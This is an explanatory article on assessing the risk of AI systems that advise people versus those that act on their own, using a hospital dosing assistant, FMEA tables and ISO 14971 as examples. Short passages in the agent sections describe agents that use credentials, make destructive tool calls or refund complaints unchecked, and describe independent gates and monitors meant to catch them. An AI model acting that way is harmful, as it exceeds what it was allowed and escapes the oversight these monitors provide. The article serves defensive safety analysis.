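# Misinformation hazards and action hazards in AI risk assessment

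## How wrong advice and wrong actions cause harm

A misinformation hazard is a source of harm that works through a person who is misled by a system's wrong or missing output and acts on it. An action hazard is a source of harm in which the output takes effect by itself, as when software places an order, deletes a file or delivers a dose. Both terms are descriptive labels, not standard vocabulary in safety engineering. "Misinformation" here means wrong information that a system gives its user, not propaganda or rumour spreading among the public, and it does not imply intent to deceive.

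The difference now matters in practice for language models. A chatbot that only answers questions is an advisory system, since nothing happens until a person acts on the answer. Developers can also let a model make tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function such as sending an email or changing a database. A model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results, is an AI agent. If its calls run without a further human decision, it is an executing system, and its output instructs a machine instead of advising a person. Engineers already have methods for finding hazards before they cause damage, including FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis, a table of how each part or step can fail), the medical-device standard ISO 14971, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback). Analysts using any of these methods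 need to account for the person who decides whether to act on an output, and for what changes when no one makes that decision.

### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines harm as injury or other damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers). The American edition, AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019), counts data as property, along with objects and equipment. Other industries define harm more narrowly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that ISO 26262, the main car-safety standard, limits harm to physical injury or damage to persons. Under that definition, deleting a database does not count as harm. A firm's loss on a mistaken trade fits even the ISO 14971 definition only if money counts as property, though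 the firm would certainly call it harm.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. These definitions roughly follow the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). A fault in a dosing formula is a hazard as soon as a programmer writes it. The risk depends on how many patients receive doses calculated with it and on what the drug does to them.

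Sources disagree about whether wrong information is a hazard. The Johner Institute points out that a false number on a screen cannot injure anyone directly, but is a link in a chain of causes that may end in a hazard. Many companies therefore reserve the word "hazard" for the last link before a person is exposed. That convention is reasonable, but it applies to wrong actions as well, since an order in a hospital computer does not injure anyone directly either; the drug does. Wrong advice and wrong actions differ in whether the chain from output to harm includes a person deciding to go along with the output.

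### A dosing assistant, in several designs

Suppose a hospital's dosing assistant reads a patient's record and calculates a drug dose. The correct dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, so this patient, who weighs 70 kg, should get 350 mg. But somebody has entered the weight in pounds, 154, in a field meant for kilograms. The assistant multiplies 154 by 5 and gets 770 mg, more than twice the correct dose.

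In the advisory design, the assistant displays 770 mg to the doctor, and harm follows only if the doctor believes the number and orders that dose. In the executing design, the assistant places the order itself, without the doctor's decision. A pharmacist might still query the order, or a nurse might refuse to give the drug. "Executing" therefore describes one step of a process (here, placing the order), and an analyst has to specify which step is meant before the term is much use in assessing risk.

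Between display and execution there are designs that mix the two:

- The assistant prepares the order and waits for the doctor to confirm it. This is an approval step.
- The assistant announces the order and places it after, say, ten minutes unless the doctor objects. A doctor who is busy in the operating theatre has then consented by saying nothing.
- The doctor writes the order and the assistant checks it. If the doctor can override the resulting alert, it is a soft warning. If the assistant refuses the order and the doctor cannot get past the refusal at that point, it is a hard block, or in clinical papers a hard stop.

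The advisory and approval designs both require the doctor to act before anything happens, but approval takes less work. A doctor who reads a displayed dose still has to write the order, and may notice something odd while doing so. In the approval design, the order is already written and the doctor only has to click. Experiments are needed to determine how much this difference matters.

A hard block is also an action hazard, even though it only stops things. Set at 500 mg, it would catch the 770 mg error in any of these designs. It would also refuse the correct 600 mg dose for a patient who weighs 120 kg, and the delay could harm the patient even though the doctor believed nothing false. Koopman and Widen describe a real case, in which robotaxis stop to avoid a crash they cannot otherwise rule out and then obstruct emergency crews. San Francisco's responders reported at least 55 incidents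 of interference, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. None of these definitively injured anyone, but they delayed crews on their way to people who needed help.

### Two older ways of drawing the line

Engineers were separating advice from action long before language models could do either. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be automated to a different degree at each.

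For the dosing assistant, the stages are fetching the patient's weight and laboratory results, estimating how the patient will handle the drug, choosing a dose, and placing the order. The advisory design may already automate the first three completely, and switching to execution changes only the fourth. The pounds-for-kilograms error enters at the first stage, so the weight is equally wrong in both designs.

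Parasuraman and colleagues also warn against treating the human's part as fixed. Automation, they write, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and it can require new coordination from the operator. A doctor who used to calculate doses and now watches a machine calculate them has a different job, and may check the doses better or worse than before. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore judge a design first by its effects on human performance, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

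MIL-STD-882E goes further and bases developers' obligations on this distinction. For hardware, an engineer can multiply a failure rate by a severity. The Department of Defense considers this unworkable for software because the chance that a single software function fails is "difficult at best" to determine and past data do not supply it. Instead of a failure rate, the standard uses the software's degree of control, which it divides into five categories. The category and the severity of the possible accident together determine how much checking the developers must do. The table applies these categories to the dosing assistant, assuming that a wrong dose could kill. The standard does not bind hospitals, so the third column is only an illustration.

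| Category | What the software does | Dosing assistant | Checking required when death is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | Sets an infusion pump that nobody can stop in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard; or displays information that an operator must act on at once | Places the order, with an independent check before the drug reaches the patient; or sounds an alarm to stop an infusion | Same as category 1 |
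| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that a person or other controller must complete; or gives information for critical decisions; in both cases with redundant, independent safeguards | Prepares an order for signature; or displays a dose | Same, without the analysis of code |
| 4. Influential | Gives information for decisions, where avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | Charts earlier doses for later review | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
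| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor informs anyone about it | Tallies staff training hours | None |

Software that acts generally ranks above software that informs, but there are exceptions. Displaying a dose and preparing an order for signature are in the same category, and an alarm, which only informs, ranks above an order that waits for a doctor. The categories reflect how much opportunity remains for something independent to catch the error, and execution is one of several ways to remove that opportunity. The Department of Defense adopted degree of control as a stand-in because it had no usable failure rates, so the ranking does not show that acting software does more damage.

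The categories are still in use. The current text of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), and an Air Force supplement (2026) applies the same five categories at one of its test complexes, with letters in place of numbers. Assigning functions to categories is harder than it looks from the table. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, searched for published guidance on this and found next to none from the previous ten years. Their own procedure starts every hazardous function in category 1 and moves it down only when the design justifies the move. They count redundant controllers as independent only if, among other conditions, the controllers take their data from different sources and reach their decisions separately. A doctor who checks the assistant's 770 mg only against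 the assistant's own screen fails the condition about data, so the doctor's signature is weak evidence of a second safeguard.

### Three views of where the risk lies

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about how much the line between advice and action matters, because they can disagree about how often the doctor catches the assistant's errors. If the assistant produces a wrong dose in a share *e* of cases and the doctor catches a share *c* of the wrong doses, wrong orders go out in *e*(1 − *c*) of cases with the advisory design and in *e* of cases with the executing design. Execution therefore multiplies wrong orders by 1/(1 − *c*). This is a tenfold increase if the doctor catches nine in ten wrong doses, and a 25% increase if the doctor catches two in ten.

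One view is that risk changes decisively when a system executes actions itself. Its proponents expect *c* to be high, at least for gross errors, and add that people do more than catch wrong numbers. For vehicles, Koopman and Widen argue that existing safety terms rest on assumptions from human-supervised operation, including that a sensible person will keep the machine within the conditions it was built for, as a pilot avoids extreme weather. Without a driver, the vehicle has to enforce those limits itself. An executing system can also repeat an error across a whole ward before the first bad result comes back, which the formula above leaves out because it covers only one order at a time.

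Others hold that the distinction between advice and action matters little because people approve what machines propose, which implies that *c* is low. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Koopman and Widen report a US investigation of a driving-automation system that human drivers were supposed to supervise. The system's collisions with emergency vehicles totaled at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death, and it was eventually recalled, partly because it did too little to keep drivers attentive. The case shows that a supervisor can be present and still fail to prevent a crash, but it can't be used to estimate *c* because crashes that drivers avoid by braking in time go unreported.

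The remaining view is that most harm comes from bad inputs, confusing interfaces and missing limits, whether a system advises or acts. If so, the priority is to reduce *e* and add automatic limits that stop a wrong dose no matter who ordered it. The weight field that accepts pounds is at fault in every version of the dosing assistant. A limit that stops a share *b* of the wrong doses multiplies the bad orders by (1 − *b*) under both designs, so a good enough limit could stop more wrong doses than the doctor does. (The calculation assumes that the doctor catches the errors that get past the limit as reliably as the rest. The doctor is probably worse at catching them, since the limit has already removed the obvious ones.) The recall of the driving system also supports this view, because the other reason for the recall was that the system did not restrict itself to the conditions it was designed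 for.

MIL-STD-882E also ranks design changes above warnings. Its first choice is to remove the hazard through design, followed by other design changes, engineered devices that interrupt the accident, warnings, and finally procedures and training. The Department of Defense does not let a program record a hazard as eliminated because of a warning or training, however good. A soft warning on the 770 mg order could lower the risk, but the hazard would stay on record until somebody fixed the weight field.

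## Failure tables when nobody checks the output

In an FMEA, the weight field that accepts pounds becomes one row in a table. The method began in military and industrial engineering, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual order of work. A team first breaks down what the system has to do into steps. For each step, it lists the failure modes, or ways the step could go wrong, and looks for their causes. It then traces the effects of each failure, first on the step and then on the surrounding system. Last, the team scores every failure mode and proposes fixes, normally starting with the worst scores.

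Each failure gets three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how hard the failure is to notice, so a higher score means worse detection. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000.

### Scoring the dosing assistant twice

Suppose a team scores the pounds-for-kilograms error (the scores are invented). It gives severity an 8, because more than twice the correct dose could badly injure the patient, and occurrence a 3, because staff rarely type pounds. In one design, a pharmacist reads every dose before the drug leaves the pharmacy, and the team gives detection a 4. In the other, the assistant sends its order straight to an infusion pump and nobody reads it, so the team gives detection a 9.

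| Design | Effect of the wrong weight | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist reads the dose first | 770 mg ordered instead of 350 mg | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Order placed directly | Same | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Order placed directly, log read the next morning | Same | 8 | 3 | 4 or 9 | 96 or 216 |

The software is identical in all three rows, including the faulty weight field. The 4 in the first row reflected the pharmacist's checking, but the detection column doesn't record who does the checking. A team that reuses its old worksheet for the executing design could easily copy the 4 along with the other scores and report 96 for a system in which no one is left to notice the error.

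The third row is harder to score. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes detectability as the degree to which something "can be discovered or noticed". By that definition, a nurse who reads the assistant's log every morning counts as a means of detection, since 770 mg looks as odd in a log as on a screen. The team can therefore argue for a 4, which brings the RPN back down to 96, but the patient still gets 770 mg. The log does help staff treat the overdose sooner and prevent the next one. But for the detection score to mean anything for an executing system, the team has to count only what someone or something catches before the drug goes in.

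A failure table can list the checks that its detection scores assume. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario did this for radiotherapy. They scored detection on the assumption that a standard quality programme, a physicist's chart check and the therapists' own checks were in place. They deliberately left out a test of each patient's individual plan, to get a baseline for judging how useful that test was. A hospital could likewise score detection without its pharmacist's checks before deciding to do without a pharmacist.

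The gap between 96 and 216 comes entirely from the detection score, on which the nine physicists agreed least, even after discussing their differences. A team can therefore use an FMEA as a reminder that removing a human check matters, but it is a poor way to measure how much.

### The objection to multiplying scores

The scores are ranks, and the distance from one rank to the next can vary. In the hospital FMEAs that Shebl and colleagues studied, an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. If the other scores are equal, a failure scored 8 is six times as frequent as one scored 5, but its RPN is only 60% higher. A failure scored 9 is roughly eight times as frequent as one scored 8, but its RPN is only 12.5% higher. Ranks like these give only an order, so multiplying them produces a number with no clear meaning.

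Shebl and colleagues cite several further problems identified by the engineer John Bowles. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible RPNs, so ties are common, sometimes between very different failures. The dosing assistant's RPN of 216 is also the RPN of a failure that scores a middling 6 on every scale. The same small change can also affect equal RPNs differently. A failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 has an RPN of 192, and so does one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first RPN to 256 but the second only to 216.

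The step from 96 to 216 is slightly more than a doubling. By the earlier formula, 1/(1 − *c*), the risk itself rises by that much only if the pharmacist catches about 56% of the wrong doses, and nobody choosing a 4 and a 9 had that rate in mind.

Car makers have moved away from multiplying the scores. In 2019 the American and German industry associations introduced a look-up table called action priority, which rates each combination of scores high, medium or low. Rangel and colleagues applied both methods to the same 63 failure modes. With scores that leaned towards severity, the table flagged 7 for action. The older rules, which take the top quarter of RPNs plus anything with a severity of 8 or more, flagged the same 7 and another 23, and took more than twice as long to apply.

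This improvement creates a problem for executing systems, because the look-up table gives detection the least weight of the three scores, and losing the pharmacist affects the detection score. Rangel and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that preventing errors works better than catching them, which is hard to dispute as a design principle. A team could keep the new table and still account for the loss by scoring how often a wrong dose reaches a patient, instead of how often a wrong weight reaches the field, because removing the pharmacist would then raise the occurrence score.

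### Separate teams, different tables

Better arithmetic would not help much if two teams analysing the same process listed different failures. Shebl and colleagues tested for this in 2009 with two multidisciplinary groups from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each group carried out its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

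*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) tabulates the results. Each group found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were common to both, about a fifth of all the different failures found. The RPNs added up to 1,165 in one group and 4,518 in the other, and the groups disagreed on the five most serious failures. One group made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with 9 in common. A hospital manager with money for only a few fixes would have chosen different ones depending on which group reported.

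That test was small, with two groups and one pair of drugs, and the two hospitals may really have had different weaknesses. The same doubt applies to a radiotherapy comparison, *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021). Two institutions analysed the same procedure on the same equipment, and only 6 of their top 20 failure modes matched. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each institution works day to day. If they are right, the tables differ partly because the institutions do, and a hospital cannot safely use another hospital's table.

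Shebl and colleagues then compared the antibiotic tables with three years of incident reports from the trust. The groups had foreseen the kind of incident in 13 of the 22 usable reports. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither group had listed although staff reported them more often than any other kind of incident. Staff report only a small fraction of errors (1% of prescribing errors in one study), so the comparison is weak evidence about frequency, but it is much better evidence of a gap in the tables. That gap would matter for a dosing assistant, because when it fails to place an order, there is no wrong number for anyone to question.

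The groups also left out recording the patient's weight, which a senior doctor pointed out when reviewing the tables. Shebl and colleagues had asked 56 other health professionals to review them and got three replies, all from senior doctors. The groups could have omitted the row that produced 96 and 216 too, and no scoring method can rank a failure that is missing from the list.

Shebl and colleagues still consider FMEA useful for getting different professions to map a process together, and both groups did map the main steps correctly. They advise also using other sources, such as incident reports, and not making lower scores the aim. Even the mapping takes time that staff may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's introduction in a Finnish children's department, where staff proposed 19 topics and completed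 8. Seven of the other 11 fell through because the participants had no time.

Keeping a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) up to date is particularly difficult for AI agents because developers keep changing them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a new prompt, model, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects. They would need to revise the agent's FMEA at the same time.

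### What the three scores leave out

The table has no column for some properties of executed actions, most obviously reversibility. A nurse can cancel a wrong order while it waits in a queue, but cannot take back a drug that is already in the patient's blood. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from industry, universities and civil society, treats reversibility separately from the stakes of an action. It classes financial transfers, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. An FMEA team could include reversibility in the severity score, but the table would then not show that an undo function is one way to lower that score.

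Speed and repetition are missing as well. Rangel and colleagues point out that none of the three scores covers how long an error runs unnoticed or how many patients it reaches. In their own list, 14 of the 52 failure modes that involved planning software or treatment machines could affect more than one patient, and they suggest adding a fourth score for this. With an executing system the numbers can grow quickly. If a software update strips the unit from every weight, and the assistant places 40 orders an hour, a log review eight hours later will find 320 suspect orders. In the table they are still one row. A pharmacist reading those doses one after another would probably have stopped long before the three-hundredth. (The trading firm Knight Capital is the best-known case of one fault repeating at machine speed.)

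Permissions are easy to overlook because an FMEA starts from what each step is meant to do. The access that lets the assistant place orders may also let it cancel other doctors' orders. Since nobody designed "cancel a colleague's order" as a step, it gets no row in the table. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) make a similar point about software tools in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. A single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub can let an agent both read other people's proposed changes and commit its own code, so an analyst who lists "GitHub" as one component is grouping two very different powers.

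Harm can also occur when every step worked. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, which a language model then presents as current. A technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed. That is a misinformation hazard, and an assistant that could act would carry out the old procedure itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that FMEA concentrates on individual components and functions, while some other methods start from the unwanted event. That focus on components seems poorly suited to agent software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) manually examined 385 faults from 40 widely used code repositories and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. STPA starts from the interactions between components, and researchers have compared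 it directly with FMEA.

### Adaptations for AI agents

Pan and colleagues propose an FMEA table for AI systems that fills some of these gaps. Its row for unsafe actions lists excess permissions, a mistaken target and the lack of any rollback among the causes. The warning signs include attempts to use credentials or make destructive calls. As a control, they recommend an independent gate that checks every tool call before it takes effect and that the agent cannot switch off. This gate would do the checking that the pharmacist did. They also recommend a second monitor for sequences of calls that look ordinary individually but do not fit the task. One of their suggested measurements is the proportion of unsafe actions intercepted before any outside effect, which is much closer to what a hospital needs to know than a detection score of 4. The table has not been tested on an agent in the paper's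 case studies, which cover self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and simulated perception errors.

An organisation using the GovTech framework that Khoo and colleagues describe starts by listing what an agent can do on its own, such as running code, making payments or publishing official statements. It also lists the agent's parts and the design of the system around it. For each entry, it considers whether the agent could fail, an attacker could manipulate it or a tool could malfunction, and what damage would follow. *Risks of agentic systems*, from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of a customer service agent that refunds every complaint without checking because it is meant to resolve as many as possible. The agency's ready-made register contains 46 risks, each with recommended controls.

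This deals well with permissions, since "making payments" gets an entry whether or not anyone planned for the agent to make a particular payment. It does less to separate advice from action, because one of its categories, endangering users, covers both inaccurate information and harmful actions. An organisation would have to split those entries itself to see where a person still has to act before harm can occur. GovTech supports each risk in the register with a real example or an academic study. This is good evidence that the risks exist, but it does not show that two organisations using the register would identify the same ones, which the antibiotic groups failed to do.

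The Partnership on AI addresses the narrower question of how much real-time monitoring an agent needs. It says the answer depends on the stakes, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memory between sessions. The monitoring has to halt the agent or call in a person while the task is still running, so a log read the next morning would not qualify. The Partnership acknowledges that this can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly tuned monitors may overwhelm the people who watch them. It supports the case for monitoring with experience from safety-critical industries, but it illustrates the three factors with examples, which do not establish that the factors identify the agents most in need of monitoring.

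In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their six failure modes include agents that share a weakness because they run on similar models, and agents that reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. A hospital that replaced its pharmacist with a second AI agent might therefore have no grounds for keeping the 4. If both agents read the same weight field, they will both accept 154 kg. The report offers methods for studying such failures, including simulation and staged testing, but leaves the organisation to do the testing and to rate severity, which depends on the setting.

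Two groups did test their adaptations. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy called MAST from more than 200 traces (full task logs) of seven multi-agent systems. It has 14 failure modes in three categories. Poor specification of the task or the agents' roles accounted for 42% of the failures, poor coordination between agents for 37%, and poor checking of the result for 21%.

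They also measured whether people could apply the list consistently, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Three annotators began with a kappa of 0.24 and reached 0.88 after rewriting, splitting and merging the definitions. An AI model applying the finished list agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77. The improvement suggests that vague definitions cause a good deal of the disagreement in failure analysis. Rangel's physicists also disagreed less once they had rewritten their failure modes as concrete scenarios. But the MAST annotators were labelling failures that had already happened, which is easier than imagining them beforehand, as the antibiotic groups had to do.

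MAST could give an FMEA team a better starting list of failure modes, and perhaps rough occurrence scores, although the systems it covers ran on models such as GPT-4o that are now well out of date. It does not help with severity, because Cemri and colleagues define a failure as the agents not achieving the task. Under that definition, a wrong answer to a maths problem is a failure, but deleting somebody's files while completing a task is not.

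The other test comes closer to a working FMEA. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) replaced the detection score with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. They tried the method on an unfinished agent system that checks audit documents, in 220 runs on synthetic data, 100 of them with a planted error. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the method passed 243 of them to human reviewers. This saving is less impressive than it looks, because 220 of the 243 findings came from a quirk of the simulator, which had counted hidden system files as missing documents.

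The monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. The system was applying an invoice template to every type of document, and the resulting noise hid everything else. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers have to repair defects like this before they can expect to detect individual errors. The sorting used severity alone, so the new exposure score did not affect the result. The monitors also worked from records of completed runs, so on the dosing assistant they would have done the job of the nurse with the morning log.

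## Medical-device risk analysis when the clinician's decision is removed

A failure table includes the pharmacist's check only as part of a detection score. The check is easier to find in an ISO 14971 analysis, because the manufacturer writes out the events that lead from a hazard to an injury. A person's decision can be one of those events, with its own probability.

The events lead to a hazardous situation, which is the exposure of people, property or the environment to the hazard. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, so the probability of harm is P1 × P2. The manufacturer rates the severity of the harm separately.

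The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), India's unaltered edition of ISO's guidance, gives the example of a live wire inside a device. The insulation cracks (a probability of 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1), the user switches the device on (0.1), and the user takes off the cover (0.1). The product of these four is P1, the probability that a user is exposed to a bare wire at 220 volts, which is 1 in 100,000. P2, the probability that the exposure causes a given injury, is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives a probability of death of 1 in 100 million.

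Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues (2024) note in *A Farewell to Harms* that manufacturers often enter ratings from a company scale in their risk files instead of true probabilities. Multiplying these ratings has the same problem as multiplying FMEA scores.

### Where the doctor's acceptance belongs

To analyse the dosing assistant this way, the manufacturer first has to decide what the hazard is. In a similar case, where a bug makes a program display the wrong medication, the Johner Institute finds that the bug, the display and the drug all fit the standard's definition. If the manufacturer picks the drug and defines the hazardous situation as a patient receiving the wrong dose, the events leading to it are the assistant producing a wrong dose and the doctor accepting it. P1 then includes the doctor's acceptance, and P2 covers only what that dose does to the patient.

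ISO's guidance puts the boundary between P1 and P2 earlier for laboratory tests. The hazardous situation can be a clinician receiving a wrong result, which puts the clinician's belief in P2. The boundary is there so that engineers can estimate P1 without knowing much medicine and clinicians can estimate P2 without knowing how the analyser works. But the standard leaves the choice to the manufacturer, and the product of P1 and P2 is the same either way. The guidance also lists "inappropriate therapy" as a possible hazardous situation, which moves the clinician's belief back into P1.

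Keeping the earlier boundary becomes risky once the assistant places its own orders. The guidance suggests putting the hazardous situation at a point beyond the reasonable control of the manufacturer and the device's user. For a displayed dose, that point comes when the doctor reads the number. For an assistant that executes orders, it comes later, because the manufacturer's software also controls the order. A manufacturer that kept the earlier boundary might also keep the old P2, which clinicians had estimated on the assumption that a colleague would look at the number first. Keeping that P2 would be the same mistake as copying the 4 into the new failure table.

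ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has a separate rating for people's ability to avoid harm, called controllability, alongside severity and exposure. Koopman and Widen consider that rating potentially problematic for vehicles with nobody driving. ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, has no such rating, so an analyst has to look for the human contribution in P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, or P2, the probability that it leads to harm.

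### Harms per day, with and without the doctor

Suppose the assistant recommends 1,000 doses a day, of which 1% are wrong. The doctor accepts 60% of the wrong ones, and 10% of the wrong doses given to patients cause harm. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that nobody catches a wrong order after the doctor enters it. P1 is then 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.006, and P2 is 0.1, which gives an average of 0.6 harms a day.

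| Design | Doses a day | Wrong doses | Wrong orders that go through | Harms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Direct execution | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Direct execution, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Direct execution with a hard block that stops 90% of wrong orders | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The doctor reduces harm only by catching 40% of wrong doses, so a hard block that stops more than 40% reduces harm further. With a 90% block, the executing assistant lets through 10% of wrong doses, compared with 60% for the advisory one, and so causes a sixth of the harm. An assistant that acts within good limits can therefore be safer than one that gives advice without them.

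However, the comparison makes execution look better than it should, because the hospital could put the same block on the doctor's orders. Advice with the block would cause between 0.06 and 0.1 harms a day, depending on how many of the remaining errors the doctor still caught. The only reasons to remove the doctor would then be speed, cost, or the doctor catching almost nothing.

Volume affects harm more than anything else in the table. At 10,000 doses a day, a block would have to stop 94% of wrong orders to get back to 0.6 harms a day. A risk file can leave this out, because ISO's guidance lets manufacturers express probability per use, per device, per hour of use or within a population. Measured per use, the risk of direct execution is 1 in 1,000 at either volume, so the tenfold increase in injuries does not show. A manufacturer could fairly reply that ten times as many patients also get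 their drugs, but the hospital still needs to know that it should expect ten injuries a day.

Some of the calculation's simplifications are also questionable. The 60% must be the acceptance rate for wrong doses, which may be far from the rate for all doses. The measured uptake of harmful advice in Kenya is the right kind of figure. The calculation also assumes that every wrong dose is equally likely to cause harm. According to ISO's guidance, clinicians are likely to question large errors and accept plausible ones. Large dosing errors are presumably also more dangerous. If the four doses the doctor would have caught are twice as likely to injure the patient as the other six, direct execution causes 1.4 harms a day instead of 1.0.

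The block can also cause harm. Suppose it refuses 1% of the 990 correct doses, about ten a day, and one in 20 of these delays harms the patient. That adds 0.5 harms a day and brings the total back to 0.6, no better than the doctor without a block. ISO's guidance has a clause on risks that arise from the controls themselves. A hospital that reports only how many wrong orders its block stops leaves out the harm from delaying correct ones.

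### Controls that still work when nobody is reading

ISO 14971 gives manufacturers an order of priority for risk controls. Inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures, then information for safety, such as warnings, instructions and training. ISO's guidance illustrates the order with a ventilator whose software might fail and drive too much air into a patient. The inherently safe design uses a blower that cannot produce high pressure. An over-pressure valve is a protective measure, and an instruction to use only the manufacturer's breathing hose is information for safety.

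For the dosing assistant, safe design could mean a hospital scale that sends the weight directly in kilograms, so nobody has to type it. The hard block at 500 mg is a protective measure. A notice beside the weight field ("kilograms only") is information for safety. This order is much like the one in MIL-STD-882E, which also ranks warnings and training near the bottom.

Under direct execution, some of this information no longer has a reader. A message under the displayed dose that advises the doctor to check the weight has no effect if no doctor sees the dose. The person typing the weight can still read the notice beside the field, and the engineer who installs the assistant can still read the manual. A manufacturer therefore has to determine who will read each warning and whether that person can still stop the dose.

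The same problem affects protective measures. ISO's guidance includes both automatic cut-off valves and alarms in that group, but only the valve works without someone to respond. If an assistant sounds an alarm at 770 mg while a pump delivers the drug, the alarm formally counts as a protective measure, but whether it protects anyone depends on how near the nurse is and how fast the pump runs.

Warnings give limited protection even when someone reads them, so removing the reader may reduce safety less than it first seems. In another of the guidance's examples, a manufacturer tests the warnings on a single-use device. The tests show that users would understand the risk of reusing it, but some would probably ignore the warning and reuse it anyway. The guidance concludes that the manufacturer may need controls outside the user interface. It also acknowledges that documents written for laboratory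 staff do not always reach the clinicians who act on the results.

A bigger change is in who controls the remaining risk. When a manufacturer of laboratory equipment cannot control a risk by design or protective measures, it passes the risk to the laboratory, along with information on how to control it. The laboratory's staff can then check results before reporting them. A hospital that buys an executing assistant can accept the remaining risk in the same way, but has nobody to control it dose by dose. Unless the hospital adds its own check, the manufacturer's design and automatic limits are the only protection.

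### Unknown failure rates in software

The calculation also assumed that the assistant's error rate is known. Engineers can measure how often many hardware parts wear out or break. But a software fault has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and manufacturers have no agreed method for estimating how often this will happen. ISO's guidance allows them to cautiously set an unknown probability to 1 and estimate the rest of the chain.

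IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, also requires manufacturers to assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. The Johner Institute points out that this requirement remained after the 2015 amendment. The institute welcomed the removal of an older passage on the subject, because a manufacturer that treats harm from software as certain will find nearly every such risk unacceptable. It prefers that manufacturers estimate the real probability.

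Whether a probability of 1 is realistic depends on which event it is assigned to. The dosing assistant's weight field accepts pounds, so 1 is the correct probability for the fault. Staff typing pounds is a separate event, and the hospital can count how often it happens. If the manufacturer instead assumed that every dose was wrong, it would calculate that 1,000 doses a day cause 60 harms with advice, 100 with direct execution and 10 with execution behind the hard block. These numbers are absurd as forecasts, but the ratios between the designs are the same as before, so the manufacturer can still use them to compare designs and see what the doctor and the block contribute.

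The manufacturer can't make that comparison if it leaves probability out of the assessment. BSI, the British standards body, advises in *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* that risks from software faults most often need to be evaluated on severity alone. An overdose of 420 mg is equally severe whether a doctor or a machine ordered it, so a severity-only assessment rates the advisory and executing designs the same and doesn't show that a human check has been removed.

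ISO's guidance offers a partial remedy by tying the rigour of software development to the severity of the consequences and to the effectiveness of controls outside the device. A doctor who reads every dose is one such control, so removing the doctor is a reason for stricter development and testing even if nobody can say how often the software fails. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) also added a risk-based approach to the safety classes for medical software.

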